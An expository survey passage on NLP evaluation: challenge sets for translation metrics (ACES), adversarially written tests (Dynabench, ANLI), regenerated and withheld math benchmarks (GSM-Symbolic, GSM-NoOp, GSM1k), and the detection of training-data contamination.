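BERTScore never receives the source, so its result is unavoidable. UniTE receives the source, but its percentages add up to only 102.2, so it made almost no use of it on these items. It nearly always gave "male" the higher score. UniTE-src, which has the same design but no reference, did not have this problem, which suggests that the reference made UniTE less sensitive to the source.

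Items on ambiguous words gave similar results. In one, the German source contains "Brühe", the reference has "stock", and the metric must choose between "vegetable stock" and "penny stock". Across all items that depend on the source, UniTE got 51% right and UniTE-src 78%. COMET-22 was the best reference-based metric with 67%, and COMETKiwi the best overall with 84%.

Amrhein and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a second test. One reference mentions only that the air in the house was cooler than in the apartment. The good translation adds that the apartment had a broken air conditioner, while the incorrect one puts it in the house. When the source also contained the explanation, COMETKiwi's accuracy rose by 17 points and UniTE-src's by 11, but UniTE's by only 2.

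### Metrics that followed the reference's wording

The other main shortcut resembles the word overlap that HANS tests. One reference translation is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." The incorrect translation is identical except that "Garza" replaces "Madonna". The correct translation has the right names but different wording: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though."

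In the easier versions, the good translation is closer to the reference. Accuracy fell much more steeply from the easiest version to the hardest for reference-based metrics than for reference-free ones.

The items from PAWS-X were hard for both reference-based and reference-free metrics. In one, the incorrect translation swaps Oslo and Zurich but otherwise stays close to the reference. Reference-based metrics got about 53% of these items right, little better than guessing, and reference-free metrics got about 62%. These averages exclude BLEU and similar metrics that only count overlap with the reference.

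Amrhein and colleagues also corrected real translation errors in two ways, once with the reference's word and once with a synonym. In one example, a system had translated a dinosaur's claws as "crumbs". One good translation uses "claws", as the reference does, and the other uses "talons". Both are right, so the choice should make little difference. The table shows how much average accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the good translation used the synonym.

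| Error in the incorrect translation | Reference-based | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | −11 | +2 |
| Overly literal phrase | −16 | +6 |
| Untranslated word | −22 | +2 |

Reference-free metrics have a different weakness. In one group of items, the incorrect translation is a copy of the source sentence. Several reference-free metrics nearly always scored the copy higher than the correct translation, probably because it matches the source exactly. KG-BERTScore, which ranked first overall, got only about 27% of items right in the untranslated category as a whole. COMETKiwi, also reference-free, did well on the copied sentences, so a metric can avoid this error without a reference.

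Low scores in the wrong-language category are weaker evidence that a metric is faulty. When the target language is Spanish, the good translation is machine output and the incorrect one is a professional translation into Catalan. A reference-free metric that isn't given the target language can reasonably score the Catalan higher, as Amrhein and colleagues expected.

### From 2022 to 2026

Amrhein and colleagues submitted ACES again in 2023, when 33 metrics scored the whole set. COMETKiwi and KG-BERTScore had the highest scores. COMETKiwi was a year old, and the organisers now included it as a baseline. Only a metric that assigned random scores did worse than BLEU.

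Some developers entered metrics in both 2022 and 2023. Several of these metrics improved and others got worse, and even those that improved scored lower in some categories. ACES still showed clear differences between metrics in 2023, and no metric was best in every category. Reference-based metrics still made too little use of the source and relied on surface overlap with the reference.

The comparison ends there, because ACES wasn't among the four sets submitted in 2025. None of the sets from 2022 were:

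| Year | Set | Language pairs | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ACES | 146 | 36,476 | 68 phenomena, mostly accuracy errors |
| 2022 | DFKI | 1 | 19,347 | Over 100 linguistic phenomena |
| 2022 | HWTSC | 1 | 721 | Five kinds of critical error |
| 2022 | SMAUG | 2 | 632 | Five kinds of critical error |
| 2025 | GAMBIT+ | 33 | 289,443 | Gender bias |
| 2025 | SSA-MTE | 11 | 12,769 | African languages |
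| 2025 | CoDrift | 3 | 3,326 | Translations that drift off topic |
| 2025 | MSLC25 | 2 | 369 | Poor translations and odd cases such as empty text |

Two of the 2025 sets examine problems close to those in ACES. GAMBIT+ reverses the gender test by using source texts that don't reveal a worker's gender, so a masculine and a feminine translation should score the same. All the metrics in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two scores. With over 8,500 source texts per language pair, even a trivial difference can be significant, so its size matters more. The average gap was under 4% for some metrics and over 100% for one.

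SSA-MTE compares metrics with human ratings of translations involving African languages. Most correlations were below 0.4. The best neural metric submitted, MetricX-25, did about as well as chrF, a formula from 2015 that counts shared character sequences.

chrF was also among the best metrics in the main 2025 evaluation when it came to scoring individual passages, a result that surprised the organisers. Yet it had one of the lowest ACES-Scores in 2022. The two evaluations used different texts and languages, but a metric can also agree with people about ordinary translations and still miss planted errors. ACES was built to reveal such errors and can't replace the main evaluation.

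CoDrift found that metrics including COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave high scores to translations that began faithfully but continued with fluent, irrelevant text. The best metrics from earlier rounds therefore had other weaknesses, though this doesn't show how 2025 metrics would do on ACES.

The 2026 conference took place in October. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the organisers' paper on that year's metrics, subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". This finding is about metrics in general and doesn't show whether ACES would still distinguish between them.

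### What the arrangement solves

Adversarial SQuAD went years without scores for the newest models. At WMT, the newest systems all process the same challenge set items within weeks of the set's submission. The papers remain available in the proceedings. ACES is free to download with its scoring scripts, so the developer of a new metric can compare it with the 2022 metrics without waiting for a conference.

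Renewing the tests each year also helps prevent saturation. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a human evaluation of one system on two of WMT's standard test sets. For widely used languages, the 2024 set was "nearly solved", while the 2026 set was much harder, though the two evaluations used partly different evaluators and slightly different rating scales.

But WMT reruns an old challenge set only if someone submits it again. ACES was resubmitted in 2023, whereas MSLC was replaced by a new, smaller version in 2025. Because no set from 2022 returned in 2025, developers can't directly compare challenge-set scores from the two years. The sets within one round aren't comparable with each other either, because each team that builds one chooses its own subject and method of analysis.

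Coverage depends on what volunteers want to study and how much the developers can process. WMT's 2026 instructions for metric challenge sets list ACES first among the examples from previous years, but ACES would be hard to submit under the new rules. Each team may submit at most a million tokens, although it can ask the organisers for help if this is a serious obstacle. ACES has 36,476 items, so the limit allows about 27 tokens per item. If all four sentences in an item count, the short item about the baker would barely fit, and most ACES items are much longer.

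Developers may also skip language pairs outside the official list, which had 21 pairs in 2026. A full run of ACES requires scores for 146 pairs.

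## Dynabench: test items written against current models

Dynabench is a website where people write test items while a live model answers them. The items that fool the model go into the next test. Dynabench aimed to renew its tests whenever models caught up, whereas WMT relies on the challenge sets that volunteers choose to contribute each year. Researchers at Facebook built the platform with several universities and presented it in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). Its method comes largely from an earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which became one of Dynabench's first four tasks.

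### How an item gets into the test

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected ANLI in three rounds. One of the passages is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. Each round works as follows:

1. A crowd worker gets a passage and a target label, here "entailment", and writes a hypothesis to match. In this case it was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name.
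2. The model answers at once, and the worker sees the probability it assigns to each label. Here it wrongly chose "neutral", and the worker suggested that the word "believed" had misled it. When the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.
3. Two other people check each item that fooled the model, and a third decides if they disagree. The item counts as a verified error if two checkers agree with the writer.
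4. The researchers divide the verified errors among training, development and test sets. The training set also gets the items that the model answered correctly, which nobody checks.
5. They train a new model on the enlarged training data, and the next round begins against that model.

In the third step, checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round and only about half in the other two. Without this step, the test would have contained many items that the model got right or whose answer was unclear.

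### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, FEVER and round 1 | The same and round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
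| Apparent error rate | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the team converted to NLI. In rounds 2 and 3, the system chose at random among several copies of RoBERTa, trained with different seeds, so that writers wouldn't just exploit the quirks of one copy.

Nie and colleagues then tested models with different training data. The table gives percent accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing scores 33%.

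| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | The same, FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa | The same and round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT | All of the above and round 3 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | All of the above and round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
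| XLNet | All of the above and round 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

BERT scores zero on the round 1 test because that test contains only items this model got wrong. RoBERTa scores above zero on its own rounds (19.3% and 20.4%) only because each item had to fool one copy of the model, and another copy sometimes got it right. All of these models date from 2019 or earlier. They did well on ordinary NLI, and the last RoBERTa in the table scored 92.6% on SNLI.

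Training on all three rounds more than doubled RoBERTa's round 3 score, but much of that gain may come from clues in the hypotheses. A RoBERTa trained on the same data without the passages scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within 3 points of the model trained with them. A RoBERTa trained only on hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing, so the useful clues seem to be specific to ANLI.

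Part of the ANLI test set comes from writers whose items never appear in the training data. Nie and colleagues call the difference in scores negligible, but the three fully trained models scored 3 to 5 points lower on this part than on the whole test. Models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI showed no such gap. Models that had learned the habits of individual writers would produce this pattern. ANLI is therefore a better test for models that haven't been trained on it.

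### Extending the method to four tasks

Dynabench started with these four tasks. The error rate is the share of items that fooled the model and passed a human check.

| Task | Rounds | Items | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The NLI rate is far above the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported over their three rounds, although all but about 1,000 of the items seem to come from those rounds. The two papers probably use different counts. One may include every attempt and the other only the items the researchers kept.

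The procedure varied with the task. In reading comprehension, a question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer shared too few words with the question writer's answer. For sentiment, workers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they wrote from scratch. The hate speech team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. For about half of the items in the last three rounds, the analysts also made a small edit that reversed the label, as in a contrast set.

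### Searching for unknown weaknesses

HANS tests for a known shortcut, so a failure on its non-entailed items points to a particular cause. In Dynabench, writers look for anything that fools a current model. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of, and writers can look for new ones once models no longer have them. But a low score on Dynabench items doesn't show which ability the model lacks.

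Finding out what the items test takes a separate study. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours sorting all 3,200 ANLI development items by the kinds of reasoning they require. The share that involved numbers fell from 41% in round 1 to 20% in round 3. Williams and colleagues suggest that the models had improved at numbers, which would have pushed writers toward other topics.

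The change in passages better explains the drop in items that required numbers. Most round 3 passages came from sources other than Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates. Even in round 3, about 40% of the Wikipedia items required numbers, compared with 17% of the news items and 4% of the fiction items.

Open-ended writing can also miss weaknesses that researchers already know about. Nie and colleagues tuned RoBERTa on development items from the NLI sets that Naik and colleagues made in 2018, then tested it on items from the same sets. Adding ANLI to its training data raised its accuracy on number items from 62% to 81%, but hardly changed its scores on items with misleading negation or word overlap.

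### Does the target model distort the test?

Gardner and colleagues' warning against fitting items to one model's quirks applies directly to Dynabench. For contrast sets, they accepted trying a few early edits on a model to choose which phenomena to cover, as long as this was kept separate from writing the items themselves.

ANLI's results support this concern. With the same training data, BERT scored 28.8% on round 3 and RoBERTa 22.1%, although RoBERTa was better on ordinary NLI. After full training, XLNet also beat RoBERTa on round 3 but lost to it on round 1, which targeted BERT. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses shared by RoBERTa models, so using several copies could not average them out.

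Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of this objection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. In their main experiment, they filtered existing items instead of collecting new ones, removing those that simple classifiers could answer using a given model's internal representations. They repeated this with 18 models. Filtering with a stronger model made the remaining items harder for nearly all the models. On MultiNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest.

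However, the filtered sets were poor for ranking models. Nearly every model fell several places when it and the filter were based on the same pretrained model. Stronger filters also left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may come from doubtful labels.

Phang and colleagues found that most models scored near chance on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI. The largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues warn against strong conclusions because only two of their models had been targets when datasets like ANLI were collected. Still, the combined evidence suggests that ANLI is hard for models in general and unfairly hard for RoBERTa.

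Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to this whole approach in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argue that finding items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test, because it rewards models for being different from the model the items were written against, even if they are no better.

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right but miss a different hundred. If a test contains only the questions the first model missed, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the first model's pretraining data, so that a new model makes different mistakes.

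Their other objection is that few items will test skills the target model has already mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills without losing points. Bowman and Dahl would rather fix ordinary test sets by making them larger, labeling them more carefully and choosing better items. They do accept occasional contests that measure how hard it is to write valid items against each of several systems, which would be fairer because every system would be a target.

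Kiela and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They propose using several different kinds of model as targets, and began with two in a fourth NLI round. This should reduce the advantage a model gets from being different from a single target, but they admit that no choice of current models can account for future ones. To preserve coverage, they recommend testing on all rounds and on good ordinary test sets, perhaps with less weight on older rounds. This only works if researchers follow the advice, and they often use a single round.

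The Dynabench paper also acknowledges that the method is expensive. An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for a checked SNLI item and $0.64 for a MultiNLI item. The price will probably rise as models become harder to fool. The paper expresses hope that the tests will last long enough to justify the expense.

### Comparing scores across rounds

Two models' scores on the same ANLI round are as comparable as on any fixed test set, provided that the items weren't written to fool either model. A score on round 2 can't be compared with one on round 3, because the items came from different passages and had to fool different models. The error rates during collection are also an unclear measure of progress. The verified error rate rose slightly from round 2 to round 3, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell from 8.1% to 6.9%.

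Kiela and colleagues reply that translation researchers already accept this, since nobody expects BLEU scores from different years of WMT to match. More usefully, they propose that developers upload their models so that the platform can rerun them automatically on every round. This would make old and new models comparable, but only while the platform is running and has working copies of both.

### Label errors

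The linguist who sorted the development items disagreed with the gold label on 3.3% of them in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. About another 3% could reasonably have had more than one label. These rates are low for a test made of items on which a model and a person disagreed, and the human checks are probably the main reason. However, the estimates depend mainly on one person's judgment, and two of the three people who conducted the study had also helped build ANLI.

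Some labels have gone out of date since then. One passage describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders* as a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the gold label is "entailment". That was right in 2019, but in 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses the current date will be marked wrong.

### How later models did

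In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six base models on the 1,200 development items from round 3. Even with worked examples in the prompt, none of the models scored above 70%, including the largest, Llama 3.1 405B. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the study's other NLI sets.

Only about 5% of the round 3 items had a wrong or debatable label, so faulty labels can't explain most of the remaining 30 points. Contamination doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. Almost every item shared a run of eight tokens with the training data that Madaan and colleagues searched, but this was probably because the passages came from public sources.

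The 70% ceiling applies only to base models from 2024 and earlier. The study left out models trained to reason before answering, and the best of those in 2026 would probably score much higher. Once scores pass about 95%, label errors and ambiguous items will make it hard to tell models apart.

ANLI also began to receive less attention before models had saturated it. According to Madaan and colleagues, among the papers that introduced major large language models, only GPT-3's reported a score on any NLI test.

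### What became of the platform

MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its hardware benchmarks, took over Dynabench from Facebook. Facebook Research's old code repository, *dynabench*, now directs contributors to MLCommons. At the time of the takeover, MLCommons reported that Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 collected examples, all free for the public to use.

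MLCommons' undated page *Data-centric ML* lists goals of supporting the existing tasks, adding three a year, adapting the platform for experiments with large language models and finding a sustainable way to fund the research. The page doesn't report any recent rounds, so it is unclear whether Dynabench is still collecting items as of December 2026. The method depends on ongoing support more than a fixed challenge set does, because each new round needs a running model, writers and people to check their work.

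The three original ANLI rounds don't depend on the platform. Nie and colleagues released them in a separate public repository. Phang and colleagues later used the development items to test newer models, as did Madaan and colleagues.

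## GSM8K variants: regenerated and withheld test questions

Dynabench relied on people to write new items whenever models did well on the old ones. Another reason to replace old items is that developers train large language models on web text, which can include published tests and their answers. A team can keep its test out of the training data by withholding it, but then nobody else can check the gold labels or run the items on a new model.

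Some published sets may have escaped this contamination. HANS is one possible example, at least in the training data that Madaan and colleagues searched. But most developers don't release their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behavior.

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a public set of math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. In one question, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, and many researchers suspected that contamination had inflated the scores. A team at Apple responded by generating new versions of the public questions. A team at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, commissioned similar questions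 and kept them private.

### Turning a question into a template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. In one question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The model has to subtract the other toys from the total to find the number of balls, which is 14.

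The template replaces names and numbers with variables. It allows 5 to 100 blocks, animals and rings, a total of 100 to 500, and an answer of 85 to 200, and the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. Here are two versions that fit these rules:

| | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| First new version | 40 | 25 | 15 | 180 | 100 |
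| Second new version | 72 | 18 | 33 | 250 | 127 |

A program generated 50 versions of each question, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions each. The researchers read ten versions of each question, and later rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They put eight worked examples from GSM8K before each question.

The table gives results for six of the 25 models, all from 2024. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the 50 tests.

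| Model | Original questions | New versions | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 ± 2.9 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Of the 25 models, 21 scored well above their average for the new questions on the original ones. Scores stayed close to the original when only the names were changed, but fell more when the numbers were changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesized that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

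The column with two added conditions provides little evidence about either explanation, because a longer calculation gives any solver more chances to make a mistake. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes the answer $18.

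### The irrelevant clause

The last column comes from GSM-NoOp, named after the "no-op", a computer instruction that does nothing. Each question contains an extra clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

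The shortcut here is to use every number in the text, which usually works because school problems rarely contain numbers that aren't needed. Like the distractors in Adversarial SQuAD, the added information doesn't change the correct answer. But it is about the same kiwis as the question, so a model can't rule it out for being about something else.

Every model did much worse on GSM-NoOp, and Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave some models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. Scores barely moved, except that some weaker models improved a lot.

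### Are the drops larger than chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that much of the variation is what one would expect from tests with only 100 questions. If a model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, its score on N questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

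For an accuracy of 88% on 100 questions, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Phi-3.5-mini's drop from 88% to 82.1% is less than twice that. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence that the models as a group did worse.

Two of those four significant results look like errors in the published table. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B have the same average and standard deviation on the new questions (25.6 ± 3.25), although they scored 50 and 33 on the original questions. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have identical results. Someone probably copied the numbers from one row to the other.

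In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the drops are significant for most models under a different statistical test, which compares the average over the 50 new test sets with the original score and treats the original score as exact. An average over 50 test sets is very precise, so even a small gap counts as significant. But the original questions contain only one of many possible sets of numbers, and Phi-3.5-mini's score on them is 1.7 standard deviations above its average on the new test sets, which isn't very unusual.

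Mirzadeh and colleagues also argue that a model that truly understands a question should still answer it correctly when only the names change, so its score shouldn't vary at all. This is a reasonable standard for consistency, and the models failed it. But it's a much stricter claim than that performance drops on new questions, and inconsistency alone isn't evidence of contamination. They concede that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

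The best analysis so far is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and compared each question with its own variants, which removes the differences in difficulty between questions. For version i of question j, they model the probability p of a correct answer as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{new}_{ij} + u_j$$

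Here "new" is 1 for a generated version and 0 for the original, u is the difficulty of the question, and β₁ measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result at a 5% threshold. The base version of Gemma 7B was not among the eight, which is consistent with the suspected copying error.

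### Larger numbers

The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. In the toy template, the original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie outside the allowed ranges, so the program could never generate the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums right in 82.1% of the versions from this template, and in 86.6% if the ranges were closer to the original numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was under one point.

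Długosz and colleagues confirmed the shift across the whole set, not just in one template. They measured the size of a question's numbers by summing their base-10 logarithms, which gives 5.1 for the original toy question and 6.4 for the first new version in the table. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

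Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem and judged it minor, because models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. Of the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If each question takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, this difference would explain about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

The remaining causes seem to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues had it write a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic. For two of the 20 models, Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data. The original paper had suggested this explanation for all of them.

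### Are the irrelevant clauses really irrelevant?

On GSM-NoOp, Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models, which chance can't explain. The main objection to the test is that some of the added clauses may reasonably affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers had Opus write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 of these were usable.

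On these questions, the drop was about as large as in the original study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 remove every clause that a sensible reader might take into account. In one rejected clause, officials later counted three of a basketball player's shots as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which could change the total. A clause about days off in an earlier month passed. Only 117 questions remained, and on those the clause lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

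I think this shows that ambiguity matters a great deal, but not that it explains the whole original result. A language model did the filtering, and Tang and Qu's work on minimal pairs suggests that such filters can remove valid items that models find hard. With 117 questions, the usual formula gives a margin of error of around 4 points for a model that gets 95% right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this formula makes error bars too narrow for small tests, so the true margin is probably wider. However, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero under a more lenient filter, in which Opus kept 36% of the clauses.

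Some of the published failures are also hard to excuse. One question asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, and adds that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90. The kiwi question is less clear, since a reader might wonder why it mentions the small kiwis. Testing people on the same questions would help settle this, but Apple has not released them.

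The rest of *GSM-Symbolic* is public, including the templates and the generated questions, which Apple's page links to on GitHub and Hugging Face. Anyone can test a model on the same 5,000 questions or generate new ones. But GPT-4o already averaged 94.9% in 2024, so the basic version probably can't distinguish between the leading models of 2026.

### GSM1k: a matched set that stayed private

Changing a question's numbers doesn't help if a model has memorized the method for solving it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, avoided this by having people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 entirely new questions. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what share price would earn him a $24 profit (the answer is $44).

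A drop on new questions is evidence of contamination only if they are no harder than the old ones, so most of the work went into matching the two sets:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8K questions that took a certain number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. They weren't allowed to use a language model.
2. Reviewers checked the question, and other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the answers differed, the team discarded the question. This and a final quality check reduced 2,108 questions to 1,375.
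3. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the team removed another 170 questions to bring the two sets closer.

Zhang and colleagues then checked in several ways how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K questions and 4.4 GSM1k questions, but only 14 people took part, so this test can't rule out a modest difference in difficulty. They also tested two models trained before GSM8K existed and found similar scores on both sets, but models that old solve few such problems anyway.

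### Which models dropped

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, reported drops of up to 13 percentage points. The latest version, which includes runs from as late as July 2024, reports a maximum of 8 points. The maximum is therefore not very stable, although the general pattern held across several changes of prompt.

Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

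The pattern within model families is stronger evidence than any single score. For a model that gets about 70% right, chance alone can produce a 3.6-point difference between sets of this size. An 8-point drop is well beyond that, but many of the smaller drops aren't.

Even the models that scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still got more than half of GSM1k right. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so having seen the test questions no longer makes much difference.

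### Does a drop mean contamination?

To test whether models had seen the GSM8K test in training, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the test's text. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models with higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was weak. The main text reports a rank correlation of 0.36, while the abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the relationship much stronger. The other statistics in the paper fit the weaker relationship better.

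The Llemma models are one exception. They assigned the GSM8K text a very high probability, and their public training data contain a few of its questions, yet their scores barely dropped. Another exception is a version of Mistral trained using a separate model to score solution steps. It had one of the largest drops, even though it assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, for example by collecting very similar questions or by releasing whichever version scores best. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, also concludes that the GSM1k results don't separate contamination from other explanations.

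More recent attempts to detect contamination directly have produced conflicting results. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a method called CoDeC, which checks whether a model becomes more or less confident about a text after seeing other examples from the same dataset. Examples normally help with unfamiliar text, so a fall in confidence suggests memorization. Among four small open models, confidence fell on 21% to 78% of GSM8K items, but never on a version in which the researchers had redefined the arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that the models had memorized parts of GSM8K. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the examples show how the new operators work and so would help more with the changed version whether or not a model had memorized the original.

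*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, classifies GSM8K as low risk because the models' responses were all different and varied widely in length. This is weak evidence, since a model that has memorized an answer can still explain it in many ways.

### What happened to the promised release

Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three open models with different origins had reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. They seem to have kept the promise, at least in part. Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset page on Hugging Face lists public test files with a question and a numerical answer for each item. One of the files dates from around March 2025, though the page may have become public later. The team also promised a permissive MIT licence, but the licence field in that file is empty. There seems to have been no announcement, so many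 researchers may not know the set is available.

The team had also planned to keep testing new models, but Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, is labeled "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". For at least some time after that, nobody outside the company could have tested a new model on the full set. Now anyone can, but a model from 2026 may have been trained on it. No GSM1k scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

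To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that run them, so the questions were not completely secret even though they were kept off the web. The researchers thought those companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few extra ones in case of a leak. If a model later did better on the questions it had received than on the extra ones, that would suggest a leak, although so few extra questions could reveal only a large difference.

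### Marker strings, encryption and private halves

Test makers can also publish a set and try to keep it out of training data. One way is to put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search for the code and drop any document that contains it. Outsiders can also prompt a model to complete the code, and if it can, it was probably trained on the files.

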